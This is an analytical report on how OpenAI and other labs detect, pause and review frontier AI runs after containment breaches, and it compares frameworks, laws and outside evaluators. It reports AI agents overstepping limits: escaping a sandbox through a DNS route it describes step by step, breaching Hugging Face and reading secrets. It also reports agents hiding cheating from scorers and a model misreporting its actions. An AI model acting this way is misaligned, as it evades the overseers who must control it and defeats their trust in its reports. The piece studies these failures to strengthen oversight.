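OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of the system detecting concerning activity. If a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams at any hour, and they can end the run. If they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the flag is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

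This makes pausing the default for severe alerts, instead of continuing. The responders of 27 June had confirmed that agents were misusing the package server, so they could not have called that alert false and would have had to pause under the new rule. But the rule would have applied only if the system had classed a scan of the internal network as severe. It also allows half an hour for the notice and another half hour for the decision, which leaves an agent plenty of time to act. On 19 July, agents read 956 secrets in five and a half hours, an average of about 170 an hour.

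Several parts of the procedure did not yet exist when OpenAI described them in August.

| Stage | In force by late August 2026 | Still being built |
|---|---|---|
| Clearance | A separate check of each paused run | Secure environments for the runs still waiting |
| Monitoring | Reasoning and actions, in tool-using training and evaluations of the strongest models | Coverage of every run that uses tools |
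| Alert | A 24-hour page for the most severe alerts | Severity levels that say which behaviors must go to whom |
| Stop | Responders can end a run, and should pause it after 30 minutes of doubt | An automatic stop if nobody answers, and a tool to find and halt all runs of one type |
| Restart | Case-by-case decisions | Clear rules on who can pause a run and who can approve its return |

The rules already in force required a pause when an alert was severe, but OpenAI was still working out which behaviors counted as severe.

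### Who approves a run

OpenAI has two safety committees. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of safety leaders from across the company, assesses what models can do and whether the safeguards are adequate, then makes recommendations. Executives can approve or reject these recommendations under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities. The Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, oversees the company's safety and security practices, including the executives' decisions.

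The published roles of the Safety Advisory Group and the board committee don't include approving individual test set-ups. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and again before release. It also says the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board committee, which allows a review by the group but doesn't require one. A new evaluation of a model that stays in the research stage doesn't trigger the required safety review, because the model isn't moving to another stage.

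A board committee could not practically approve every test. It could approve the standard that all set-ups must meet and check a sample of them afterwards, but somebody else would still have to approve each test. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that by November, every run in which a model acted as an agent needed an approved safety justification. This is the closest thing to the pre-run review that was missing on 7 July, when OpenAI restarted its cyber evaluations. The Insider doesn't say who grants the approval. If the evaluation team's own manager does, the person who needs the result also judges the risk.

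### The rules in August

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, its next flagship model. Under the company's framework, a model at this level can attack many well-protected systems without human guidance. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI was pausing any internal activity that did not meet stricter security requirements. The company also began monitoring all use of Astra with tools, after previously requiring monitoring only for training and evaluations. It applied its strictest safeguards to Astra, cyber models and all other cyber-related work.

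OpenAI applied the stricter rules because it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra. It confirmed that rating more than three weeks later, on 1 September. Acting on a rating that can't be ruled out is sensible when testing an unfamiliar model, because the evaluations that would determine its capability are themselves the risky runs.

In its 18 August post, OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release. It used the time to strengthen its research environments and extend its monitoring. OpenAI described the pause in the past tense, so outsiders probably could not check it while it lasted. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold while it ran smaller ones to see how the model behaved and whether the safeguards worked. There is no record of such test runs before the July restart.

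Anthropic took a different public position. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic had said a few days earlier that its most capable models would not need a pause if developers followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. The two companies were closer in practice, since Anthropic had its external cyber evaluations and some of its riskier training environments on hold at the time.

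OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, after the new requirements were in place, but still held back some smaller experimental runs. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives some of the evidence it had by then. Staff built simulated tests from the hardest ExploitGym tasks, with decoys that gave a model the chance to attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went for the decoys in 56% of tests. Astra never did, and it still solved some of the tasks legitimately. This is a large improvement on the behavior that caused the breach, though a simulation can't show that Astra would behave as well in every real environment.

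### The incident of 20 September

The new rules were first seriously tested in practice during a training run unrelated to hacking. An agent had to identify the author of a blog post from biographical clues, and was supposed to have access only to a stored copy of the web, not the live internet. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) quotes OpenAI's report on what followed.

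The search tool returned unrelated results, and the agent tried and failed to query other search engines directly. The agent guessed that the task came from BrowseComp, a public benchmark of hard-to-find facts, downloaded the data set from the stored web and searched it for the answer. When that didn't help, it tried to contact a public chatbot, but the web proxy blocked the request.

The agent then found a route through the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates website names into network addresses. The training environment's DNS server could reach the public internet, so the agent could use it to send questions to a public service that forwarded them to a chatbot. The agent asked for the capital of France and got the answer "Paris" after lengthening its waiting time from 6 to 19 seconds. It sent 18 more questions. Fourteen contained clues from its task, and the other four asked how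 to search the web, fetch websites or open a wider connection through DNS.

Monitoring raised an alert about 15 minutes after the agent reached the outside service, within the 30-minute target, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). A person acknowledged the alert three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically but didn't, and someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after the acknowledgement. If the 30-minute rule applied, the pause came roughly two hours late.

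OpenAI says the failure of the automatic stop led to confusion about whether the run should have been stopped at all. A reviewer who expects dangerous runs to stop automatically may assume that a run still going isn't dangerous. The automatic stop then makes people less likely to act, unless the rules require them to stop the run themselves as soon as the automatic stop fails.

The design OpenAI was building in August would not have covered this case either. It was meant to end a run when paged staff did not respond, and here someone responded within three minutes. A better design would end the run unless a person showed the flag to be false before the timer ran out.

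OpenAI then searched for similar cases and found other agents that had reached outside services through DNS. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that the monitoring had not flagged all of them as severely as it should have. In some cases, an agent's failure to get the information it was looking for was treated as a sign that it had failed to get out, even though its requests had left the sandbox. This is a weak point in the 30-minute rule, because a reviewer who makes the same mistake can dismiss a true flag in good faith. The test should be whether any traffic left the sandbox, regardless of what the agent learned.

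#### The wider pause

OpenAI stopped the affected run and later decided to pause all other training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models. The pause would last until the company had confirmed the repair and done further red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. OpenAI also abandoned the model involved and planned a new run with more alignment training. The old run's reward had already penalised this kind of behavior correctly, so the company had some reason to think more of the same training would not be enough.

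OpenAI responded much more strongly than it had in early July, when it fixed the known flaws in the package server and restarted with the same model within two days, although the September incident was far less serious. OpenAI called it "a lot less severe" than some earlier incidents, but treated it as important because it was the first since the company had strengthened its security.

Work resumed on 1 October. OpenAI says the pause lasted 11 days, which is the time from the incident to the restart. But it announced the wider pause only around 25 September, so many runs may have stopped for less than 11 days.

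#### GPT-6.1 Astra

While the pause was in force, OpenAI cancelled the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told The Wall Street Journal that the model was worse than GPT-6 Astra in two ways, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. Jain said it was not always honest with users about what it had done, and it went ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services when that might be unsafe.

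This decision was about release, and OpenAI says the training pause did not cover GPT-6.1 Astra. But the two faults matter just as much inside a laboratory, where a model that exceeds its scope tests the sandbox and a model that misreports its actions makes an alert harder to investigate. Evidence about a model can also go out of date quickly. Less than a month after OpenAI published Astra's perfect score on the decoy tests, the next version was less reliable about staying within its scope. Clearance to test one version should therefore not carry over to the next.

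The cancellation is some evidence that OpenAI will act on a bad result when that means giving up a release. But the loss was limited, because GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old and OpenAI hoped to reuse the same base model. Sam Altman described the decision as part of the normal course of business.

### What changed from October

Before the October restart, OpenAI had teams of its own agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in the configuration of OpenAI's services. They used these to escape sandboxes, move between systems, reach the live internet and communicate with agents they were supposed to be isolated from. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company concluded no way out was both easy to exploit and hidden from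 its monitors. This conclusion does not rule out escape routes that are difficult to exploit or visible to the monitors.

After July, OpenAI kept a few outside connections for measurements, logging and authentication. Its red-teaming agents found weaknesses in almost all of them, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. By 23 October the company had decided to train frontier models with no internet access until it has safeguards it considers adequate.

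METR and Redwood Research announced the day before that they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*. NDTV doesn't say when the two groups found them. If the vulnerabilities were still unfixed on 1 October, OpenAI resumed training with weaknesses that its own agents had missed.

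These results support a warning from Ajeya Cotra of METR, who worked on the investigation of the July breach. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, she calls focusing only on securing test environments a "losing battle", because agents will be much more capable in six months and will look for holes if they are still inclined to cheat. Each round of testing at OpenAI found new holes, but it also let the company close them before a model in training used them, so the testing is worth doing even if it never ends.

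#### A central stop

In November, OpenAI described Control Room, a system that supplies much of what its August plan had lacked. OpenAI's *Control Room* explains that the system tracks every research job that runs a model and can stop any job centrally. Each job has its own identifier. Before a model produces output, the software that runs it asks Control Room for permission, which Control Room refuses if the job has been stopped. Output ends within 35 seconds of a decision to stop. The Insider reports that this delay arises because the software stores each permission for a short time, and that OpenAI wants to reduce the delay to zero.

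If Control Room fails or someone attacks it, requests to the models are blocked until it works again. OpenAI had applied this to frontier research and was about to extend it to the rest. OpenAI also continually looks for models running outside the system, which should prevent a repeat of July, when staff overlooked a running version of the prototype.

The 35 seconds start only once the decision to stop the job has been made. In September, nearly all the delay came before that, while people were unsure what to do. The Control Room feature that would have helped most lets the monitoring model order a stop by itself. This will sometimes interrupt a harmless run, but a pause that someone can lift after reading the logs does much less harm than losing a run.

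### Safety cases for training runs

On 28 September, during the wider pause, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documents, ideally safety cases, before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces safety cases to safety-critical industries and treats them as arguments for deploying a system. OpenAI wants to use them earlier, before anyone has decided whether to deploy the model. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because each new level of capability brings behavior that is harder to predict than that of an aircraft or a reactor.

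#### What a case must argue

A case must cover three parts of the technical set-up, according to 卜's article *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn.

In the first part, on alignment training, the developer argues that the run will not teach the model to misbehave. The evidence includes automated and manual reviews of the training tasks, repairs to environments that reward cheating, and results from earlier runs. Developers should track whether the model recognises tests and adjusts its behavior, and set thresholds for blocking the run. The software that scores the model should not see its chain of thought. Anthropic had found that its own training leaked the chain of thought in this way.

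For containment, the developer argues that the model can't escape the sandbox. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* says the main evidence is repeated attacks on the sandbox by partly trained versions of the same model, along with tests of every service the model could access. Transcripts should be stored where nobody can later alter them, which would remove the doubt about falsified records that METR raised in its study of the breach.

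The monitoring argument is that the developer would notice an escape and stop it. The monitors have to catch nearly all known kinds of misbehavior, and the run has to pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert by its deadline.

OpenAI already had a safety case of some kind for the run that went wrong on 20 September. By its own account, the safety case assumed that the model had no way onto the live internet and that the monitors would notice if it found one. The first assumption was false. The second held for that run, but the company then found similar cases that its monitoring had rated too low. This summary of the safety case does not mention stopping a run promptly, and the stop came more than two hours late.

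A simple formula shows why this omission matters. Let c be the chance that a model escapes during a run, m the chance that monitoring misses the escape, and s the chance that staff get an alert but don't stop the run in time. The chance of an escape that nobody stops in time is then

c × (m + (1 − m)s)

If, for illustration, c is 10%, m is 10% and s is 50%, the result is 5.5%. Halving the share of escapes that monitoring misses lowers it only to 5.25%, while halving the share of late stops lowers it to 3.25%. A developer will therefore gain very little from improving its detectors while its staff are unsure when to stop a run. A useful safety case would also give evidence for s, such as results from unannounced drills.

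#### Who judges it

When the case is complete, someone from another team looks for flaws in it and writes a dissent that includes a separate estimate of the risk. The training team has to reply. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the research lead or vice-president responsible, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Each of them can veto the run.

When each reviewer has a separate veto, the most cautious one decides. This is a good safeguard if at least one reviewer loses little from a delay, but a much weaker one if all of them are responsible for meeting the same release date. People must also feel free to write a dissent. Jasmine Wang, who had co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases, was one of the three employees who said their dismissal had made colleagues afraid to speak.

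OpenAI also wants the senior leaders in charge of a run to be directly accountable for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and to have this count in their performance reviews. In the multitask model, this raises the reward for containment work that would otherwise go unnoticed. But reviewers can measure a document more easily than the safety it describes, so leaders may get credit for a safety case that is merely persuasive. If serious incidents count against them, they also have a reason to classify those incidents as minor.

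OpenAI was still putting these guidelines into practice when it published them. They cover reinforcement learning but not internal or external deployment. Their published scope also doesn't include capability evaluations, although the July breach began in one. OpenAI now requires an approved justification for each agentic run, which may fill this gap. But the contents of that justification are not public, so outsiders can't tell whether an evaluation team has to meet the same standard as a training team.

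#### The developer as author and judge

The main objection is that OpenAI writes the case, chooses the evidence and then decides whether the case is good enough. Everyone with a veto works for a company that loses money when a run stops. Mowshowitz welcomes the proposal as far better than existing practice, but he would also give vetoes to the board and to technical staff, so that one level of management doesn't hold them all. He worries about relying on a list of known dangers, because a list can look complete and still omit the danger that matters. He would also count an attempted violation as an incident even if it is blocked, because the attempt shows what the model is trying to do.

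The proposal would partly address this by giving the board's Safety and Security Committee access to the cases and giving auditors enough access to check the claims in them. If a new problem undermines a case, such as a flaw discovered in the sandbox, the company should be ready to pause every run that relies on that case. It should also publish its findings after serious incidents.

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. They can receive internal material such as unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and OpenAI describes their work as "complementing our safety cases". Six people from Apollo will spend four months inside the company testing four claims, including that training did not encourage models to work covertly against their developers and that monitoring would detect the reasoning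 behind such behavior.

Apollo's terms protect its independence fairly well. It will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any removals affect its conclusions. The terms are weaker on what staff tell the assessors. Apollo can't publish anything based on those conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo can disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something. An engineer's account of why nobody stopped a run might therefore never appear in full.

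In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz praises the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's September promise to give evaluators the same access as employees. Appointing the assessors also addresses only part of the objection, because they examine the evidence and report on it while OpenAI still decides whether to start or continue a run.

### The price of stopping earlier

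OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as running the models being monitored, although this varies a lot between jobs. It has also written of "great cost and delays to frontier research". Outside experts told Fortune (2026) that the investigation of the breach alone probably used between $4 million and $15 million of computing. Fortune (2026) reported at the start of September that a spokesperson attributed a delay of some weeks in Astra's release to the pause after the breach and the extra safety work that followed.

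OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. That claim rests on a replay of the attack. The September incident is better evidence because nobody had designed the monitors around it. The monitors raised the alert in 15 minutes, which supports the claim, but they also underrated similar cases. This suggests that replaying one known attack makes the monitors look more reliable than they are.

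Staff could probably have prevented the July breach even if they had been slow to stop the runs. If an alert had paged them 30 hours before the breach, and they had understood it and taken as long as they did in September, they would have stopped the runs with about 27 hours to spare. They would have had that much time only because the agents took more than two days to get from the internet into Hugging Face. A more capable model might need only an hour, in which case the automatic stop would matter more than the detector.

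Whether the extra computing for monitoring is worth its price depends on the run. Suppose an evaluation uses $1 million of computing and monitoring adds $200,000. Using the invented $50 million loss from the stopping example, monitoring pays for itself if it lowers the chance of a breach by at least 0.4 percentage points. If the company also counts the harm to outsiders, a reduction of 0.08 points is enough. Monitoring should easily achieve that in a large cyber evaluation with safeguards off.

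OpenAI's choice to monitor all tool-using training and evaluations of its strongest models is better supported than monitoring only the cyber tests, which would cost less. The September agent was looking for the author of a blog post, and the agent that first misused the package server, in May, could not open the files for a spreadsheet task. In both runs, as in the July evaluations, the agent's route to the answer was blocked.

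The competitive effect of the pauses is harder to estimate, because much of it depends on what other companies do. OpenAI says that it suspended its training despite the competitive disadvantage, without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. At the start of December, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared standards under which a company would have to prove that its safeguards are adequate whenever a model is about to pass a set level of capability. For the first level, the proof would focus on whether people can still monitor the model. A shared rule of this kind would reduce the disadvantage of pausing for every company that follows it, because rivals at the same level would have to meet the same requirement.

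The proposal does not specify who would enforce the levels. OpenAI would base them partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and do not capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. The figures OpenAI has published come from its internal code, so nobody outside the company can verify them.

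## What frameworks, laws and outside investigators require

The standards that Altman and Brockman proposed in December would apply when a model is about to pass a set level of capability, but a test can become dangerous without any change in the model, for example when someone leaves a network connection open. The companies' own frameworks and the laws mainly cover releasing a model or using it widely inside the company, and none of them clearly requires anyone to approve a test set-up before it runs.

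### The company frameworks

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in its April 2025 version, has two levels of dangerous capability. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before OpenAI deploys it, and a model at the Critical level, which is higher, also needs them "during development". Development includes evaluations, so the Critical requirement comes closest to covering a test set-up. But OpenAI first rated a model Critical on 1 September 2026, seven weeks after the Hugging Face breach, and it needs capability evaluations to decide the rating. A company that did only what the framework requires could therefore run its most revealing tests of a new model under the lower standard. OpenAI avoided this with Astra by tightening its controls before it had settled the rating.

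Under the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind reviews a safety case before it launches a model that has reached one of the framework's capability levels. For models that could greatly speed up AI research, this version extends the review to "large-scale internal deployments". A capability test is neither a launch nor a large-scale deployment, so the framework probably didn't require a review of the May tests in which Gemini entered three companies' systems.

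Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. The policy now relies on a public roadmap of safety goals and on risk reports, in which the company gives its own assessment of how dangerous its models are and how well it controls them. A risk report can describe how Anthropic secures its evaluations, but it covers months of work, so it can't serve as approval for a test that is about to start.

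The stricter rules that followed the summer's incidents come closer to pre-run review than the frameworks described above. Anthropic's conditions for outside testers include checking the configuration before every evaluation, and OpenAI reportedly wants an approved justification for every agentic run. Because both companies announced these rules separately from the frameworks, the rules are easier to change and possibly harder to enforce.

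The gap was already visible in January 2025, when METR published a piece, listed in its *Updates*, arguing that models can be dangerous before release and that testing them just before release is therefore not enough.

### The laws

| Rule | Date in force | What the developer has to assess |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | The legal duties behind it began on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026 | Whether a model's risks are acceptable, before continuing to develop, sell or use it |
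| California's SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Catastrophic risks and safeguards, before release or extensive internal use |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Much the same as in California |

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they review risks and safeguards when deciding to "deploy a frontier model or use it extensively internally". The law's definition of deployment excludes giving a model to a third party mainly for evaluation. A company that sends an unreleased model to a contractor such as Irregular for evaluation is therefore not deploying it, and the law doesn't require anyone to inspect the contractor's network first.

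SB 53 could still support pre-run review if a company wrote it into its framework. A promise in a blog post probably has less legal force, so Anthropic and OpenAI would make their new rules easier to enforce by moving them into their frameworks.

California also requires companies to report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days; New York's deadline is 72 hours. Most of California's definition depends on death, injury or catastrophic harm, which the Hugging Face breach did not cause. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and the test was not designed to elicit it. OpenAI's agents tried to hide their cheating from the scoring program, and ExploitGym was not designed to provoke that. It is debatable whether the attempt showed a materially greater catastrophic risk, so a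 company could plausibly decide it had nothing to report.

The EU code has the broadest wording. Companies that sign it promise to proceed with "the development, the making available on the market, and/or the use" of a model only if its risks are acceptable. The code also lists sandboxes among its security measures. But the decision to proceed is about the model as a whole, so a company could find the risks of development acceptable without asking anyone to test a particular sandbox.

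The code is also voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it. The AI Act, the EU law behind the code, applies to models that a company puts on the European market, so it may not cover a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. The July incidents happened just before the Commission's enforcement powers began. The Commission could make the code more useful for testing by stating that "development" includes dangerous-capability evaluations and that a company must check the containment for each set-up.

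The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the president and several AI executives signed in late September 2026, includes independent evaluation among its four safety measures. But the one-page document does not explain how to conduct one, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Companies and evaluators have had to negotiate the terms themselves.

### What the two investigations could examine

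On 28 July, the day before it began work at OpenAI, METR published its view of what a serious investigation needs. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR thinks investigators should be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behavior. They could learn more by removing parts of the training data and seeing how the model changes. METR expected a full investigation to take weeks or months.

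| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Six days on the premises, over three visits | Eight weeks, with an option to extend |
| Period covered | 26 June to 13 July 2026 | Includes transcripts from outside the period of the incidents |
| Staff | Answered questions and collected data | May share confidential information |

OpenAI first invited the investigators for only two days, from the evening of 29 July to the evening of 31 July. They returned on 5 and 6 August, and again on 15 and 16 August after pointing out that their data were incomplete. On the last visit they received a fuller set of transcripts and corrected at least one mistake. METR had thought "PHASEONE" on the message board named a stage in the agents' project, but it referred to an agent, usually one that organised much of the group's work. If the investigation had ended after the first two days, METR would have misunderstood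 who was coordinating the agents.

OpenAI also chose the dates the investigators could cover. These began on 26 June, which excluded the sightings in late May, when staff had their first chance to stop the problem. The 27 June alert was in scope, but OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs were not. The investigators could therefore explain why agents attacked Hugging Face much better than why people let the evaluation continue.

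OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report except a general description of the scope and terms. METR's private report contained more than 100 excerpts of the agents' raw reasoning, and OpenAI limited the public version to 30. OpenAI also withheld some figures, including details of transcript length. Those details are relevant to the cause of the breach, which OpenAI blames mainly on agents that used an extremely large amount of reasoning. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

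METR used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models to analyse the transcripts. It took no payment, so it had no profit to protect, but it relied on OpenAI for its tools as well as its evidence.

A footnote in METR's report is the best evidence of how this dependence can affect an outside investigator. To its credit, METR disclosed that it knew a critical report might discourage companies from inviting investigators after future incidents, and that this "impacted judgment calls" in drafting, editing and redacting. It stands by its substantive conclusions. This kind of pressure can arise without any threat from OpenAI, because an organisation that wants to investigate the next incident has a reason to be agreeable about the current one.

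#### The criticism and the replies

A dispute over the terms became public in October. Two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, OpenAI and Anthropic wanted strict editorial control over what embedded evaluators could publish. Another person with knowledge of past dealings said that information companies treat as trade secrets can also show how risky a model is. Reuters also saw an existing contract that could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

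OpenAI replied that it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions. Under this practice, OpenAI still decides what is confidential. Anthropic said the claim did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods and conclusions. It reserved the right to approve reports from new evaluators.

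Evaluators have published a letter asking for, at minimum, independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers have signed it, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Protection from retaliation matters because a company can punish an evaluator by not inviting it back.

#### The investigation at Anthropic

METR's agreement with Anthropic, which the company announced on 9 September, looks much better as written. Transcripts from outside the period of the incidents could show whether earlier runs contained warnings. Staff who are allowed to share confidential information could explain who thought the machines at Irregular were offline, and whether anyone considered checking. Anthropic could refuse to extend the agreement, since both sides must consent, but it says it intends to give METR as much time as METR considers necessary.

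METR's work on the OpenAI incident took four weeks from the first visit to publication, with only six days on the premises. The eight-week agreement with Anthropic doesn't necessarily mean eight weeks in its offices, so the difference in time is smaller than "six days" and "eight weeks" suggest.

If the eight weeks began with the announcement, they ended in early November. As of 23 November, METR's list of updates had no report on the Anthropic incidents. METR published a report on Anthropic on 5 November, but it concerned how much AI is speeding up the company's research and was separate from the incident investigation, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* points out. METR had said such work could take months, so a late report isn't by itself a sign of trouble. Until the report appears, almost everything known about decisions at Anthropic comes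 from Anthropic.

### Evaluators embedded in the company

Both investigations started after the damage was done, whereas an evaluator already working inside the company could look at a test set-up before the test runs. In September, Dario Amodei proposed embedding outside evaluators who could publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI agreed days later that assessors should have "editorial independence".

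Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes embedded evaluators who would watch models develop during training, follow the decisions about how to build and deploy them, and talk directly to employees. The company acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what these evaluators should see or how they should report it, and that there is no settled way to fund them.

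METR's team arrived at Anthropic in October. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have offices, company hardware and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, model architecture or legally privileged information. The exclusion of privileged information could matter after an incident, because a company's lawyers may be involved in the conversations that best explain what went wrong.

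Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and Anthropic's practices. It can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise publicly without revealing the redacted information. Not every evaluator gets these terms.

| Access | Evaluator | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|
| A narrow investigation | SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| More information | None named | Without approval, but with redactions the evaluator can challenge |
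| Similar to an employee's | METR | Similar to the level above |

Anthropic will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after its current review. This is a reasonable way to build trust with a newcomer. But Anthropic has to approve the report that could earn SecureBio more freedom, so SecureBio has a reason to avoid offending the company just when readers most need to learn whether SecureBio is willing to.

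Even an evaluator that can publish may not be able to show its evidence. METR's November report came from an 11-week investigation that began before the embedding agreement. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that METR had complete independence to form its conclusions, ETV Bharat reports. He also wrote, "We redacted a lot", and accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. According to METR, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the redactions included some of the findings that most influenced its conclusions about risk. McCandlish justified the redactions by saying that the details could help other developers go faster. That is a more serious concern than commercial secrecy alone, but readers still have to trust METR's judgement. The headline of Boero (2026), *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, translates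 as a promise that the company won't be able to silence the evaluators, which goes a little too far while Anthropic can still require redactions.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture, one of Anthropic's chosen evaluators, helps businesses and governments deploy AI, so it would lose business if its findings frightened customers away. Accenture and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. METR, another chosen evaluator, meets the financial part of the standard better, but six people who use Anthropic's offices, hardware and systems are not operationally independent of the company.

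#### What they could do before a run

The terms give METR the right to look and to publish, but don't seem to let it delay or stop a test. An evaluator without that authority could still help by joining the pre-run review, trying to break out of the sandbox, and putting its opinion in writing before the test starts. A manager who goes ahead despite a written objection from METR takes a bigger personal risk than one who ignores a colleague's.

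METR has shown that outsiders can find weaknesses in a few weeks. In early 2026, one of its employees spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and discovered several new vulnerabilities. A METR employee and a Redwood Research employee did the same at OpenAI for three weeks in the autumn. Three weeks per test would be far too slow for pre-run review, but companies reuse sandboxes, so an evaluator could study a sandbox thoroughly once and then check only what has changed before each test.

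The companies have discussed two restrictions that would make this harder. The first would have company employees observe the evaluators as they work. An engineer with doubts about a sandbox would be less candid in front of a colleague, and METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff. The second would bar an evaluator embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. This would protect trade secrets, but an evaluator who had seen a misconfigured test at Anthropic could not then look for the same fault at Google.

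The companies' worry about leaks has some basis. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for accessing public models and had later probed its public infrastructure. METR believes they got no sensitive information. An evaluator with access to unreleased models becomes another target for attackers and needs security suited to that risk.

### Internal audit

An internal auditor works for the company but reports to the board of directors instead of the managers whose work the auditor checks. Jonas Schuett, a researcher in AI governance, has proposed that developers of the most advanced models employ such auditors. The auditors would look for risk controls that don't work, give the board a more accurate picture of the company's risks, and hear employees' concerns. Schuett describes internal auditing as an obvious first step that may not be enough.

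Banks and other large companies commonly divide responsibility for managing risk among three groups. At an AI laboratory, the evaluation team would be responsible for running its tests safely. The security team would set the rules and challenge the evaluation team when it breaks them. Auditors would check whether both teams do their jobs. The EU code already follows this pattern by asking companies to assign responsibility for assurance, for example to a head of internal audit.

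Auditors shouldn't approve individual test set-ups, because they would later have to audit their own approvals. They can instead sample completed tests and ask for evidence that somebody checked each sandbox. If a company skipped the check in 10% of its set-ups, a random sample of 20 would have an 88% chance of including at least one of them, since 1 − 0.9²⁰ is about 0.88. If it skipped only 2%, the chance would fall to 33%. So audits are good for finding rules that staff routinely ignore, but they will often miss the single bad set-up that causes a breach.

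Auditing suits the problem at Irregular quite well. An auditor could have asked Anthropic for proof that the test machines were offline and found that none existed, without needing to understand how Claude hacks into a server.

An internal auditor has no release deadline to meet, but is still paid by the company and may hold shares in it. Reporting to the board protects the auditor from an angry research manager, but not from a board that wants the release as much as the managers do. Internal auditors also have an advantage over visiting investigators because they spend years learning how the company works.

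### The biosafety committee as a working model

Biologists have had to get approval for some risky experiments since the 1970s. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, requires institutions that receive its money for genetic engineering to have an institutional biosafety committee, which must approve certain experiments before they begin.

A committee must have at least five members, including at least two who have no other connection to the institution and who represent the surrounding community's interests in health and the environment. Together, the members need enough expertise to judge the experiments. For work at the higher containment levels, the committee must include a biosafety officer, the specialist responsible for laboratory safety. Members can't help approve a project in which they are involved or have a direct financial interest.

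The committee reviews the purpose of the research and its set-up, including the organism, the planned changes to it, the containment level, the facilities and staff training. The NIH guidelines require stricter review for more dangerous research, and an AI laboratory could sort its evaluations by danger in a similar way.

| Biosafety rule | Example in biology | Possible equivalent for AI tests |
|---|---|---|
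| Committee and federal approval | Giving a microbe drug resistance that could make a disease harder to control | Safeguards off, with live internet access |
| Committee approval before the start | Genetic engineering with most disease-causing organisms | Safeguards off, in a sandbox with a shared service or any outside connection |
| Notice to the committee at the start | Many low-risk experiments | A sealed set-up that has already passed review |
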